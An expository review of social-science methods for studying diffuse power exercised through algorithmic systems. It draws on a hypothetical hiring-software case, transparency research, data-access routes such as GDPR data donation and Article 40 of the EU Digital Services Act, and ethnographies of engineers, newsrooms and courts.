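# Empirical methods for studying diffuse power exercised through algorithms

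## Power without a clear holder, and what would count as evidence of it

Software now ranks job applications, search results, news and loan requests, and social scientists have spent the past two decades trying to find out how much influence it has over the people affected. Often, several organisations, their staff and their machines all contribute to a result that none of them decided on. This makes it hard to study power in the usual way, by finding a decision and then the person who made it. Researchers have therefore borrowed methods from anthropology, the history of science and the field experiments that economists run to detect discrimination.

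### A rejection that nobody decided

A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A logistics company advertises a planning job and 900 people apply. The company rents its recruitment software from a vendor. Years ago, an engineer at the vendor chose a default setting that takes points off any application with more than six months between jobs, because such gaps usually meant that the applicant had skipped a page of the form. Nobody at the logistics company has ever opened the menu that contains this setting. A model that the vendor fitted to the company's past interview choices then ranks the applications. One applicant, who spent a year nursing a parent, ranks 61st. The recruiter has only one afternoon, so she reads the first 50 applications and closes the vacancy, and the software sends everyone else a rejection.

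She ranked 61st, but would have ranked 44th with the default off. A model trained on other records might have ranked her even higher, and a recruiter with a free day would have read far enough down the list to reach her. The engineer had never heard of her, and the recruiter assumed the list was in order of merit.

In such cases, power means influence over what people do or can do. A *holder* is a person or organisation that could decide, alone and knowingly, to change the effect. *Diffuse power* is influence that arises from many actors, rules and machines, with no one clearly in command of it. The logistics company could have switched the default off in a minute, but it was not a holder because it did not know the default was on. Once somebody tells the company, it becomes a holder and the power is no longer diffuse. If it then leaves the setting alone, later rejections of this kind can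 be attributed to it.

Who holds the power also depends a lot on which effect is in question. The recruiter could reverse this applicant's rejection with a phone call, if anything drew attention to it, but can do nothing about the wider pattern, in which people with career gaps lose out at every employer that left the default on. The vendor perhaps could change that pattern. Researchers therefore have to specify the effect before asking who holds power over it, and two studies of the same software may reach opposite answers without either being wrong if they examine different effects.

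Researchers in this field usually study an *algorithmic system*, meaning code together with the data, staff, users, rules and institutions that make it work. Computer scientists use "algorithm" more narrowly, for an abstract description of a procedure, and Dourish (2016), in *Algorithms and their others*, points out that in running software the algorithm may not be in any one place. For instance, the procedure that prevents congestion on the internet governs the computers at both ends of a connection, which often run code that different people wrote for different organisations. Schinkel (2023), in *Steps to an Ecology of Algorithms*, a review of anthropological work, reports that software developers often cannot show a visiting researcher where the algorithm is, and adds that talking of "systems" does not make it easier to observe.

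Dourish retells an episode in which Occupy Wall Street activists suspected Twitter of censorship because their protest never appeared in its list of trending topics. Twitter's engineers denied censoring the protest but could not explain its absence. They knew which properties of posts counted and how much. But the result also depended on what millions of people were posting that minute and on how users reacted to the list itself, so even the complete code would have left most of the absence unexplained.

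### Where the idea comes from

The idea that power need not belong to anyone comes mostly from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality*, published in French in 1976, he denied that power is something "acquired, seized, or shared" and located it in countless unequal relations between people. He did not think outcomes were accidental, since doctors, parents and officials pursue quite explicit aims locally, and their tactics link up into larger strategies with a clear logic, although often "no one is there to have invented them". *Michel Foucault*, a teaching handout (Hendricks, 2014), collects passages from his lectures and interviews that are closer to a working method. They describe power as a way of acting on other people's actions, by making some easier and others harder, and say that the analyst should begin with the smallest mechanisms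 and work upwards.

Beer (2017) applied Foucault's theory of power to software in *The Social Power of Algorithms*, the introduction to a special journal issue. Beer admitted at the end that the title was a mistake, since it suggests that algorithms *have* power when the better question is how power operates through them. Beer saw two ways this might happen. People treat a system's outputs, such as a risk score, as true and act on them, and talk of algorithms as neutral and efficient persuades organisations to install more of them. Neyland and Möllers, writing in the same issue, argued that power is an effect of the associations around an algorithm, so a researcher cannot cite it as the cause of anything. However, adopting Foucault's whole theory is a problem for empirical research, because he held that power is everywhere and no observation could count against that. A researcher who already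 believes it will find diffuse power in any office they study. To test whether power lacks a holder in a particular case, researchers have to treat that absence as a claim that might turn out false.

### What a study has to show

To provide evidence of power without a clear holder, a study must show that the system affects behavior, that how it does so can be traced, and that no single actor determined the effect or could readily reverse it.

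*Difference* is measured by comparison. Suppose the vendor switched the default off for a random half of its customers' job adverts. If recruiters then read 20 of every 100 applications from people with career gaps, against 12 of every 100 where the default stayed on, the default lowers the chance that such an application is read by eight percentage points. The comparison has to measure what recruiters do, because even a badly skewed ranking makes no difference if the recruiter never opens it.

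A lawsuit in California shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday, which sells personnel software, must face claims that its product unlawfully weeded out applicants at other companies. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's reply of November 2026, on which the court has yet to rule. Workday argues, among other things, that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at the nearly 500 that had not. But people join such a suit because employers turned them down, so their declarations would describe rejection in both groups whether or not the software mattered. A better test would compare rejection rates among all applicants,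 with and without the feature, at otherwise similar employers.

The *route* is the chain of steps from a part of the system to a person's conduct, with evidence for each link. In hiring, the links are the setting, the score, the applicant's place in the list, the point at which the recruiter stopped reading, and the refusal. Without this evidence, a difference in totals may have another cause. Workday also disputes the route. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and the company says that for the overwhelming majority "there is no evidence" that its features scored or screened them.

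Even good data tend not to show what people did with a model's output. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used one vendor's models. It treats a model's "do not recommend" as a rejection, on the grounds that each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read. This is still an inference about what recruiters did. Earlier research cited in the paper found that with smaller pools, employers shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking 18 to 31% of the time.

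Showing that an effect of power has no holder requires showing both that nobody chose it and that nobody can now reverse it. Researchers often examine only the first, which design documents, minutes and interviews can establish. The second depends on permissions, contracts and cost. An arrangement that nobody present can change may still have a definite holder elsewhere. Foucault reserved the word "domination" for such cases, in which, as a passage in Hendricks explains, a person or group has blocked relations that would otherwise shift. A shared supplier can also make an effect with one source appear to have many. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, whom one firm after another turned down, and who eventually learned that all of them used the same hiring algorithm.

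The parties' own accounts are poor evidence on this point. In the filings that Bot Mutiny summarises, Workday says that it only sells the software and made none of the hiring decisions, that recruiters decide, that two different companies built the disputed features, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. All of that may be accurate, but a company facing a claim on behalf of possibly millions of applicants would have strong reason to say it either way, just as an employer has reason to blame the software. A study that concludes nobody decided can rule out only the candidates it has examined.

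Sometimes a study will establish the difference and the route and then also find a holder. This is still a valid finding about power, but about ordinary rather than diffuse power.

### The methods and what each can show

A few more terms recur in this research. *Ethnography* is the study of a group by observing and taking part in its practices over a sustained period. A *trace* is a record that activity leaves in a digital system, such as a log entry, an edit or a chat transcript. An *algorithm audit* is a test that varies a system's inputs and compares its outputs, usually from outside. An *assistant* is a language model that answers a person in conversation. An *agent* is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, alone or with other agents. If the recruiter had asked an assistant to summarise the 900 applications, or left an agent to work through them, some links in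 the route would have been in a conversation or a machine's log, where a visitor to the office would not see them.

The same problem of evidence arises at the scale of whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that humans could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces them there, without any coordinated bid for power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work and thought to run. If institutions stop needing human work, votes and purchases also lose much of their force. Economic output could keep growing and hide the loss. Testing this argument about mechanisms would require *indicators*, quantities that researchers track over time as presumed proxies for something nobody can measure directly. An indicator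 of lost influence is of little use unless researchers have shown how the loss happens in particular workplaces and systems.

No single method meets all three requirements. Bommasani and colleagues explain why research on hiring has had gaps. Each research design misses something that another could supply. Studies inside one employer cannot track an applicant to the next employer. Correspondence studies, in which researchers send out invented applications and count the replies, cannot show how the employer reached its decision. Audits of a model outside its normal use cannot show what happened to real applicants.

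The table covers six methods, three of which need explanation. *Infrastructural inversion* studies the standards, categories, defaults and maintenance that form the background of a system. *Trace ethnography* reconstructs actions from traces, using what the researcher has learned about how a community produces and reads them. A *sociotechnical audit* also varies what users see and measures how they change. The ratings describe what a well-run study of each kind can usually show. Poor access, whether from secrecy or technical difficulty, lowers all of them.

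| Method | What it observes | What it needs | Difference to conduct | Traceable route | No holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnography | How developers, recruiters and other users work with a system from day to day | Months of access and the trust of the people there | Weak, as there is seldom a comparison case | Strong for the human steps | Strong on who decided and who could have |
| Infrastructural inversion | Standards, categories, defaults and the work of maintaining them | Manuals, version histories, people who do the maintenance | Only where a default changed on a known date | Strong from the rule to the screen | Partial: who set a default and who may alter it |
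| Dataset genealogy (the history of how a dataset came to be made) | Who made the data, for what purpose and under which assumptions | Papers, archives, labelling instructions, interviews with the makers | None | Partial: from data to model, rarely on to conduct | Partial: good on origins, weak on who could reverse them now |
| Trace ethnography | Sequences of action in logs, edits and transcripts | The records, and long familiarity with the community | Partial, through before-and-after comparison | Strong where the records are complete | Partial: who acted, less often who could have |
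| Algorithm audit | Outputs under varied inputs | Permission or means to submit many inputs | Strong for outputs; conduct is an inference | Weak | None |
| Sociotechnical audit | Outputs, and users' behaviour when their exposure changes | Consenting users and software that alters what they see | Strong | Partial: from the screen to the user | None |

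## Opacity, the limits of transparency, and routes of access

All of these methods require some kind of access, which researchers often cannot get. A system is *opaque* when the people affected by it or studying it cannot see or understand how it reaches its results. Opacity has several causes, and a remedy for one may not address the others. For example, a company that publishes its code does not help people who cannot read code.

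### Forms of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), an article on machine learning. The first is deliberate secrecy, where companies and public bodies hide code and data from competitors and from people who might game the system. The company behind COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, kept its formula secret on commercial grounds. A law that forces disclosure would reduce this kind of opacity, and so would confidential inspection by an independent auditor.

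Burrell's second form of opacity is a lack of technical literacy. If the vendor in the hiring case sent the recruiter its complete source code, she would have little hope of finding the line that takes points off for a career gap. Teaching more people to program would help eventually, but a plain description of each setting, or a programmer working on the applicants' behalf, would help sooner.

The third form of opacity remains even for an expert who has all the code. A program that learns from examples sets its numerical weights "without regard for human comprehension", as Burrell put it. She illustrated this with a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. Its inner units respond to patterns that do not resemble loops, strokes or any other features a person would use. Developers can reduce this mismatch by choosing a simpler model, though this sometimes makes the results less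 accurate. They can also estimate how much each input contributed to a result, but the estimate is itself a simplification and may mislead.

*The ethnographer and the algorithm* (Christin, 2020) adds size as a fourth source of opacity. Google's services ran on more than two billion lines of code in 2015, and at that scale even the programmers often cannot tell which part produced a given decision. This matters for diffuse power because the people who run a system can understand its decisions no better than the people subject to them.

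The default in the hiring case fits none of these four descriptions. Anyone at the logistics company would have understood the setting, but nobody looked at it. Diffuse power may often go unnoticed for this reason, and neither disclosure laws nor simpler models would help much.

### Why seeing a system may not be enough

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) dispute two assumptions that usually underlie calls for transparency: that observing a system leads to understanding it, and that understanding it allows people to govern it. They list ten limits to transparency, about half of which bear directly on diffuse power.

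One limit of transparency is that exposing power may have no effect on it. Publicity works by shaming somebody into acting, so it needs a target who fears shame and is able to act. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, who trade in personal records. Once a record has been traded, it may be impossible to trace back to its source, and the trade has so far continued despite criticism. When nobody holds the power, this difficulty is present from the start, because even a complete and accurate description of the system would not identify anyone who could be held accountable for it.

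People can also see every part of a system without understanding how the parts behave together. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had access to the whole design but could not say exactly where the fault lay. Twitter's engineers had a similar problem with the missing protest. Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend looking across the whole algorithmic system instead of inside one component. A researcher's request for "the algorithm" is usually too narrow. In the hiring case, it would produce the ranking model but would not show that the recruiter had only one free afternoon.

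Disclosed code, training data and test results can also go out of date quickly, because they describe a system on one day and the system may keep learning. Hardcastle, Henne and colleagues (2025), in *Unblackboxing How Sociotemporalities Inform AI Accountability*, found that beliefs about time affect whether anyone asks for disclosure. The team had designed a prototype that would record every party and every data transformation behind a targeted advert. Between 2016 and 2018, they interviewed 24 people who knew the trade well about the prototype, including staff of advertising firms, publishers and campaign groups. When they reanalysed the interviews in 2024, they concluded that the common story that technology always outruns regulation had influenced which kinds of accountability the interviewees thought feasible. The interviews are evidence of what these people believed, but they cannot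 show that the story held regulation back.

Disclosure can even hide information. Ananny and Crawford borrow a distinction between inadvertent opacity, where important facts get lost in a mass of published material, and strategic opacity, where an organisation publishes that much in order to hide them. Readers often cannot tell which it is. The EU requires the largest online platforms to publish yearly reports on the risks they pose. Scott and Jahangir describe these reports as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026). Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library that connects the reports to an AI assistant and returns passages with page references. This makes long reports easier to search, but it cannot supply anything the companies left out.

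Finally, transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and compare it with what other organisations publish. Someone rejected by 40 employers would need to do this 40 times, probably while still looking for a job.

The usual reply is that disclosure at least gives people something to contest, and the case of COMPAS supports this. As Christin recounts, reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, used freedom of information requests to obtain files on more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They concluded from the scores that the tool discriminated against African Americans, and published the data. Academics then used the same records to propose other ways of measuring fairness. This work required reporters who could do the statistics and academics prepared to check them, but not access to the secret formula. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper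 and Kolkman, 2019) argues that there is no accountability without a critical audience, which fits this case.

Ananny and Crawford accept that looking inside a system can prompt further investigation, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. For diffuse power, the reply is stronger than they allow. Disclosure can turn an unwitting organisation, such as the logistics company, into a holder of power, and so create the target whose absence made disclosure seem pointless. But this happens only if the information reaches someone with authority over the setting, which publishing a model's weights would not achieve.

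### What AI developers disclose

These objections concern what happens after disclosure, but the companies that build large AI models disclose rather little. The most detailed measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford, Princeton and other universities started in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The mean score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

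IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies were most secretive about how they build their models, averaging 9.2 out of 34 points for data, computing power and other resources, compared with 13.8 out of 30 for the model itself and 17.8 out of 36 for its distribution and use. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero for resources, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three.

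The 17-point fall in the mean score since 2024 overstates the change in transparency, because both the indicators and the companies changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five are new, and the team deliberately made several of the others stricter. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index, and all four scored below the mean. Without them, the mean would have been about 49, some eight points higher.

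Still, part of the decline looks real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre that hosts the project, reports that 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report on themselves, compared with 30% of those contacted in 2025. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, although Writer and IBM improved considerably.

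The index also measures how much effort a company puts into responding to it. After the team sent out provisional scores, the companies' corrections and additions raised them by 9.7 points on average. For six companies that had submitted nothing, both the researchers and an AI agent searched public documents. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company, which suggests that an ordinary user has little chance of finding it.

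Other criteria give more favorable results. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, rated 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. The mean score was 26.9 out of 42. Two OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download scored 31, among the top ten, although the company did poorly in the index. The index judged OpenAI on o3, its flagship in May 2025, whose weights it did not release. A company's openness may therefore depend on which of its models is assessed.

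Wan and colleagues found that companies were most opaque about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and what effects that use has. The last two gaps hinder research on diffuse power, because an outsider who notices an assistant steering a few users towards one product cannot tell whether this happened to 300 people or 30 million. A change in the 2025 scoring helps researchers learn whom to ask next. A developer that lacks a piece of information now earns the point if it says so and names the party that has it, such as the cloud provider that knows the energy use.

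### Six routes to the data

When a company does not publish what a study needs, researchers have roughly six ways to get data. They differ in what they show and in who can block them.

| Route | What it shows | Who controls it | Who or what it leaves out | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Public posts and counts, or a model's replies to the researcher's own inputs | The company | Private activity, and what each user saw | The company closes it or raises the price |
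| Browser extension | What appeared on a participant's screen, and what they clicked | The researcher and participant, within the browser maker's rules | Phone apps, and people unwilling to install it | The site changes its pages, the browser maker removes the extension, or participants uninstall it |
| Data donation | One person's stored history with one company, often over years | The participant, and the company that prepares the file | Light users, people with something to hide, deleted records | The company delays or thins out the file, or lawmakers narrow the right |
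| Commercial panel | Sites visited, time spent and sometimes purchases, across many companies | The panel firm | People who refuse paid tracking, and often the content of the pages | The firm changes its method or price, or closes |
| Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | Public data and, after vetting, internal data | Regulators decide and the company supplies | Smaller services, and subjects outside "systemic risks" | A regulator ends the researcher's access, or the service loses its designation |
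| Analysis inside a company | All users of a product, and the results of internal experiments | The company | Users of rival products, and results it prefers to keep private | The company stops the work or stops publishing it |

Public interfaces were for years the easiest route of access, but platforms can withdraw them. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, ended its free research interface in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, the year after. Projects that relied on either, however well designed, lost their data source partway through.

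Browser extensions avoid that dependence by collecting data on the participant's own computer. They can also alter what the participant sees, which makes experiments possible. Their weakness is that participants choose whether to take part, and sometimes what to share. ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, came from an extension whose users picked which exchanges to share. It contains isolated conversations, presumably the more amusing or impressive ones, so researchers can learn little from it about anyone's habits.

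In a commercial panel, a firm pays people to let it record their activity, then sells the records. The records cover many sites and often go back years, which a university project can rarely afford to match. But the firm decides how to recruit participants, and buyers may be unable to check how it weights the data. People who accept payment for being tracked may be less worried about privacy than most, so panels are poorly suited to studying how people avoid tracking.

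#### Data donation

In data donation, participants obtain their own records from a company and give them to researchers. The legal basis in Europe is Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The company must respond, normally within a month, and has no say in whether the participant passes the file on.

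*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used conversation records supplied by users to study how people's dealings with the assistant changed. The team recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They requested their ChatGPT files, uploaded them to the team's website and answered a survey. The team paid $2 for the survey, $5 for the conversations and up to $5 more for optional material such as uploaded files. It chose not to collect the file with names and contact details. It gathered about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026.

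The main advantage is that participants wrote most of these messages before they had heard of the study. Karnam and colleagues compare their data with WildChat, a collection from a free chatbot whose users knew that others would read their conversations. WildChat has 2.6 million users, but about 95% held a single conversation, and only 837 met the criteria for the donation study. Conversations averaged 2.6 exchanges in a random sample of 300 of those users, compared with 6.0 in the donated histories. They argue that being observed may change how people behave, but the gap could also arise because WildChat's users came to a different website for different purposes. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

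The sample is far from typical: 61% of participants were men, only four people were 65 or older, and 60% said they preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information. The entry criteria also excluded people who had tried ChatGPT for a month and given it up, so a rise in use over time may partly reflect their absence.

Half the participants lived in the United States, where the GDPR does not normally apply. They could probably donate their histories only because OpenAI lets users everywhere download them. OpenAI could withdraw that option from Americans without breaking European law, and a repeat of the study would then lose half its sample.

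#### Access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers two kinds of access to data from "very large" services, those with at least 45 million users a month in the EU. For data that is already public, researchers apply directly to the company. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and take only what they need, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). For internal data, they must also belong to a research organisation, and a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator must first vet them. If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a formal request, and the company has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it lacks the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*,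 a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to consider whether public data would be enough before they apply for vetting.

According to the Medienrat (2025), the media regulator of Belgium's German-speaking Community, the Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025 and coordinators began assessing applications on 29 October. By 19 May 2026 coordinators had received only 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most applications asked for data from social media platforms. The Commission has gone further in enforcing the older duty to share public data, fining X and accepting commitments from AliExpress.

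Two features of the law limit its use for studying diffuse power. Researchers can get data only to study "systemic risks" or their mitigation, as Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out. These risks are broad and include harm to elections, minors and fundamental rights, but a researcher who wants to know how a ranking came about has to present the question as one about such a risk. The law also never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by offering aggregated, anonymous figures in ready-made datasets. Such figures could show that a ranking changed what people clicked, but they would be little help in finding out who approved it, which would take meeting minutes, design documents or messages between staff.

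The law now covers at least one AI assistant, since the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports a conference talk by Katrin Weller, who explained that the Act has no category for large AI services and that ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web. OpenAI might therefore object to requests about conversations that involved no search. Coordinators would have to settle that point, which matters because many of the uses that interest researchers, such as advice on health or personal decisions, need no search.

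#### Analysis inside a company

Unlike outsiders, a company's own staff can see every user and every internal experiment. Karnam and colleagues summarise several studies that companies have made of their own assistants. OpenAI found that most conversations fall under practical guidance, information seeking and writing, while Anthropic found a stronger emphasis on coding. The difference is probably due partly to programmers preferring Anthropic's model, so each study describes one company's customers rather than AI users in general. Outsiders usually cannot rerun the analysis, and a company has no obligation to publish a result that embarrasses it. An outside researcher working with staff can reduce the risk of results being withheld by agreeing with the company in writing beforehand what they will measure and that they will publish whatever they find.

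### Matching the question to the route

The choice depends first on what a study has to observe. The rule below covers the cases in order, and a project with several questions may need to apply it separately to each one.

1. If the question is what a system returns for a given input, use a public interface. Save every output with its date and the version of the system, since the company may change or close the interface before the study ends.
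2. If the question is what particular people saw and did next, use a browser extension. A commercial panel will do if the names of the sites and the time spent on them are enough.
3. If the question is how a person's use changed over months or years, including the time before the study began, use data donation. Recruit some people who have stopped using the service.
4. If the answer lies in records that only the company has, check whether the service falls under Article 40 and whether the question concerns a systemic risk. If both hold, apply, and allow many months. Otherwise the remaining option is analysis inside the company, on terms that protect publication.
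5. If the question is who chose an effect or who could reverse it, none of the six routes is likely to be enough. It calls for interviews, internal documents, court filings or freedom of information requests.

When two routes would both work, the better one is usually controlled by whoever has less to lose from the answer. It is also prudent to collect a small sample by a second route from the start, so the study can continue if the first route closes.

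In the hiring example, whether the default harmed people with career gaps falls under the fourth case, because the employers and the vendor hold the scores. The vendor is not a very large platform, so Article 40 does not apply. In Europe, however, rejected applicants could use Article 15 to request their own records, which should include their scores. If a few hundred of them pooled their records, they might show that people with gaps scored lower than others with similar experience. To learn that a default setting was responsible, and that any customer could switch it off, somebody would still have to see the vendor's manual or talk to the people who configure the software.

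## Fieldwork among the people who build and use algorithmic systems

Recruiters and the people who configure their software know things that no data request would return, such as which settings everyone has forgotten and how far down a list a tired person reads. Ethnographers learn these things by spending weeks or years with these people, sitting in on meetings, asking for explanations and often doing some of the work. Where ethnographers should do this fieldwork depends on what they think an algorithm is.

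### Algorithms as culture

In *Algorithms as culture* (2017), the anthropologist Nick Seaver argued that algorithms are "multiples". *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique* (Carrigan, 2019) quotes his description of them as "unstable objects" that people enact as they deal with them. The word "enact", which comes from the philosopher Annemarie Mol, means that engineers, managers and users produce different versions of the algorithm by what they do, rather than just holding different opinions about one object.

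Seaver gave the example of a dating site in an interview, Social Science Space's *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018). Users guess how the matching works and change their behaviour to suit. Even a wrong guess may change their matches, because the site responds to their behaviour. The engineers then have to adapt the software to people acting on a mistaken theory. Something similar could happen with hiring software. The vendor's engineer might know it as a set of rules for catching incomplete forms, while the recruiter treats its output as a ranking by merit. Applicants who believe that it counts keywords might paste them in, and next year's model would then learn from their applications.

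Seaver treats *algorithms as culture*, meaning that they consist of human practices. Facebook's news feed, for instance, works as it does this week because of many past decisions by people, and if it works differently next week, people will have changed it. Seaver rejects the approach he calls *algorithms in culture*, which treats the algorithm as a separate technical thing that shapes culture and is shaped by it.

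Dourish had already found that the running code may not be in any one place, and Seaver argues that even the complete code would be only part of the system. If the vendor refuses access, a researcher can therefore still study much of the system at employers, at trade fairs and among applicants.

Seaver's starting definition of an algorithm, "it's whatever someone says it is", is too loose to show how software affects what people do. A researcher also has to find out what the software does. The recruiter's false belief that the list is in order of merit is part of how the software affects the recruiter's conduct, and nobody can tell that the belief is false without knowing about the default. Seaver's dating example depends on the same distinction between what people believe about the software and what it does.

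He also faults audits for treating the inside of a system as unknowable, which he thinks helps keep it secret, though he accepts that companies hid it first. This seems a little unfair to auditors, who often have no other way to study the system. Still, his criticism is a good reason to go beyond an audit when staff are willing to talk.

### Seaver's tactics

Seaver ended the article with tactics for studying secretive companies, mainly to collect advice he would have liked as a graduate student. He told Social Science Space that the problem is old and that anthropologists have managed to study Freemasons and stage magicians.

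He recommends *scavenging*, or gathering scattered material from wherever it turns up. According to Carrigan's notes, Seaver used off-the-record chats with engineers, press releases, his contacts' social media posts, mailing lists, patent applications and hackathons. A researcher interested in the hiring vendor could read its help pages and release notes, then go to the conference where it sells to personnel departments. Somebody there might mention the career-gap default in passing. Because the people who produce this material have different motives, the researcher records who produced each item and for whom, and looks for a second source.

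Problems getting access are also data. The researcher records who refused to talk, who had to approve a visit and what the confidentiality agreement covered. If an engineer is happy to discuss a default setting but the legal department forbids it, somebody at the vendor thinks the setting matters. If nobody there knows whom to ask about it, that is weak evidence that no one in particular controls it.

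Seaver treats interviews as fieldwork, so he analyses how the conversation was arranged and conducted as well as the answers. One of his favourite techniques was to ask engineers to explain basic recommendation methods that he already understood. People use comparisons when they teach, and his interviewees likened their work to gardening, plumbing, architecture and policing. An engineer who thinks of the job as policing will probably worry about different mistakes from one who thinks of it as gardening.

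The researcher attributes each official statement to a person or team within the company because, as Seaver points out, an engineering team does not necessarily share the views of the founder or of the intern who runs the social media account. The researcher then compares the statements. A contradiction between the sales brochure and what the engineers say may show that two departments disagree about what the product is for.

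Seaver also warns against missing irony. Critics often portray programmers as crude believers in technology or markets, and he suspects that some of these critics have taken a joke literally. A fieldworker who hears an engineer call users "just data points" notes the tone and who else is present, and waits to see whether the engineer also treats users that way.

### Human choices inside an automatic system

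*What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* (Seaver, 2018) draws on fieldwork among makers of music recommendation software. It describes Brad, one of a team of six at a company called Whisper. The team built software that takes a song, album or artist and generates an endless playlist of similar music.

Brad adjusted the weight of features such as popularity and tempo and judged the result by ear. If he liked it, he asked a teammate to listen, and then the whole team and its product manager tried it and adjusted the settings further. Plausible versions went to everyone in the company and to small groups of users, who did not know they were testing anything. If those users listened less, the product manager withdrew the change. Otherwise, the new version went to all users.

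Several groups of people had a chance to reject a playlist before it reached the public, and their reasons ranged from personal taste to a drop in listening time. Seaver advises anyone who sees no human in the loop to "look for a bigger loop", arguing that in machine learning, too, people still decide which data to use, how much error to accept and what counts as a good result.

Such a loop may or may not contain a holder. Brad could reject a setting but could not impose one, and no listener at Whisper determined what the public would hear. Google, by contrast, could reverse an effect of its photo software once it knew about it, without understanding the cause. Nobody at Google had chosen the label that the software put on Black people, but after the programmer Jacky Alciné complained publicly, a manager replied within hours and the label was gone by the next day. According to a later press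 report that Seaver cites, engineers had simply blocked the system from labelling most non-human primates.

Seaver goes further and says that such systems run only as long as the people who can change them or turn them off allow it. He means mainly news filters and recommenders, which companies revise constantly. Researchers have to establish for each system whether anyone could switch it off, and finding engineers at work inside it is not enough to show that someone could.

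### Newsrooms, courts and police departments

Most of Seaver's evidence comes from people who build software, while the sociologist Christin worked mostly among people who receive it. Christin proposes refraction, comparison and triangulation as strategies for such research.

In *refraction*, named after the way light bends as it passes from one medium into another, the researcher follows what changes when software enters a workplace that already has its own ranks, habits and quarrels. In *comparison*, the researcher studies similar software in different settings, so that differences in its use point to features of the tool or the organisation, even if outsiders cannot read the code.

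Christin's main case combines the two. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) reports that she observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015. In 2015 she also began studying one French and three American criminal courts. Her interviewees included journalists, judges, defence attorneys and probation officers. *Metrics at Work* (2020), her book about the newsrooms, draws on more than a hundred interviews with journalists.

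The newsrooms used programs such as Chartbeat, which shows in real time how many people are reading each article and for how long. Managers had it installed on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow their numbers. In some newsrooms, staff did not use it, and a few avoided it on principle. One writer who had access told Christin, "I find it kind of stressful".

In the courts, the software estimated the risk that a defendant would reoffend or fail to appear. Its supporters hoped it would reduce bias and help release low-risk people from crowded jails. Many judges and prosecutors did not use the scores, partly because they distrusted tools built by private companies. A former prosecutor preferred to look at what defendants had actually done, because "the output is only as good as the input".

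Neither the managers who bought the software nor the firms that designed it controlled how it affected the work. Staff who could ignore a number without anyone objecting kept much of the influence. In the newsrooms, influence also depended on who was responsible for traffic, how far a publication's prestige protected its editorial ambitions, and how journalists imagined their readers. Some newsrooms dismissed the figures as "vanity metrics", while others welcomed them as democratic feedback. USApp's *Book Review* (2021) of *Metrics at Work* notes that the book's two main newsrooms used the same analytics software.

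The numbers still mattered. Christin also reports that most newsrooms used them to arrange the homepage and decide what kinds of headline to write. An editor who looked at the numbers could place an article low on the homepage even if its writer never looked at them. A researcher who asked only writers would have missed this.

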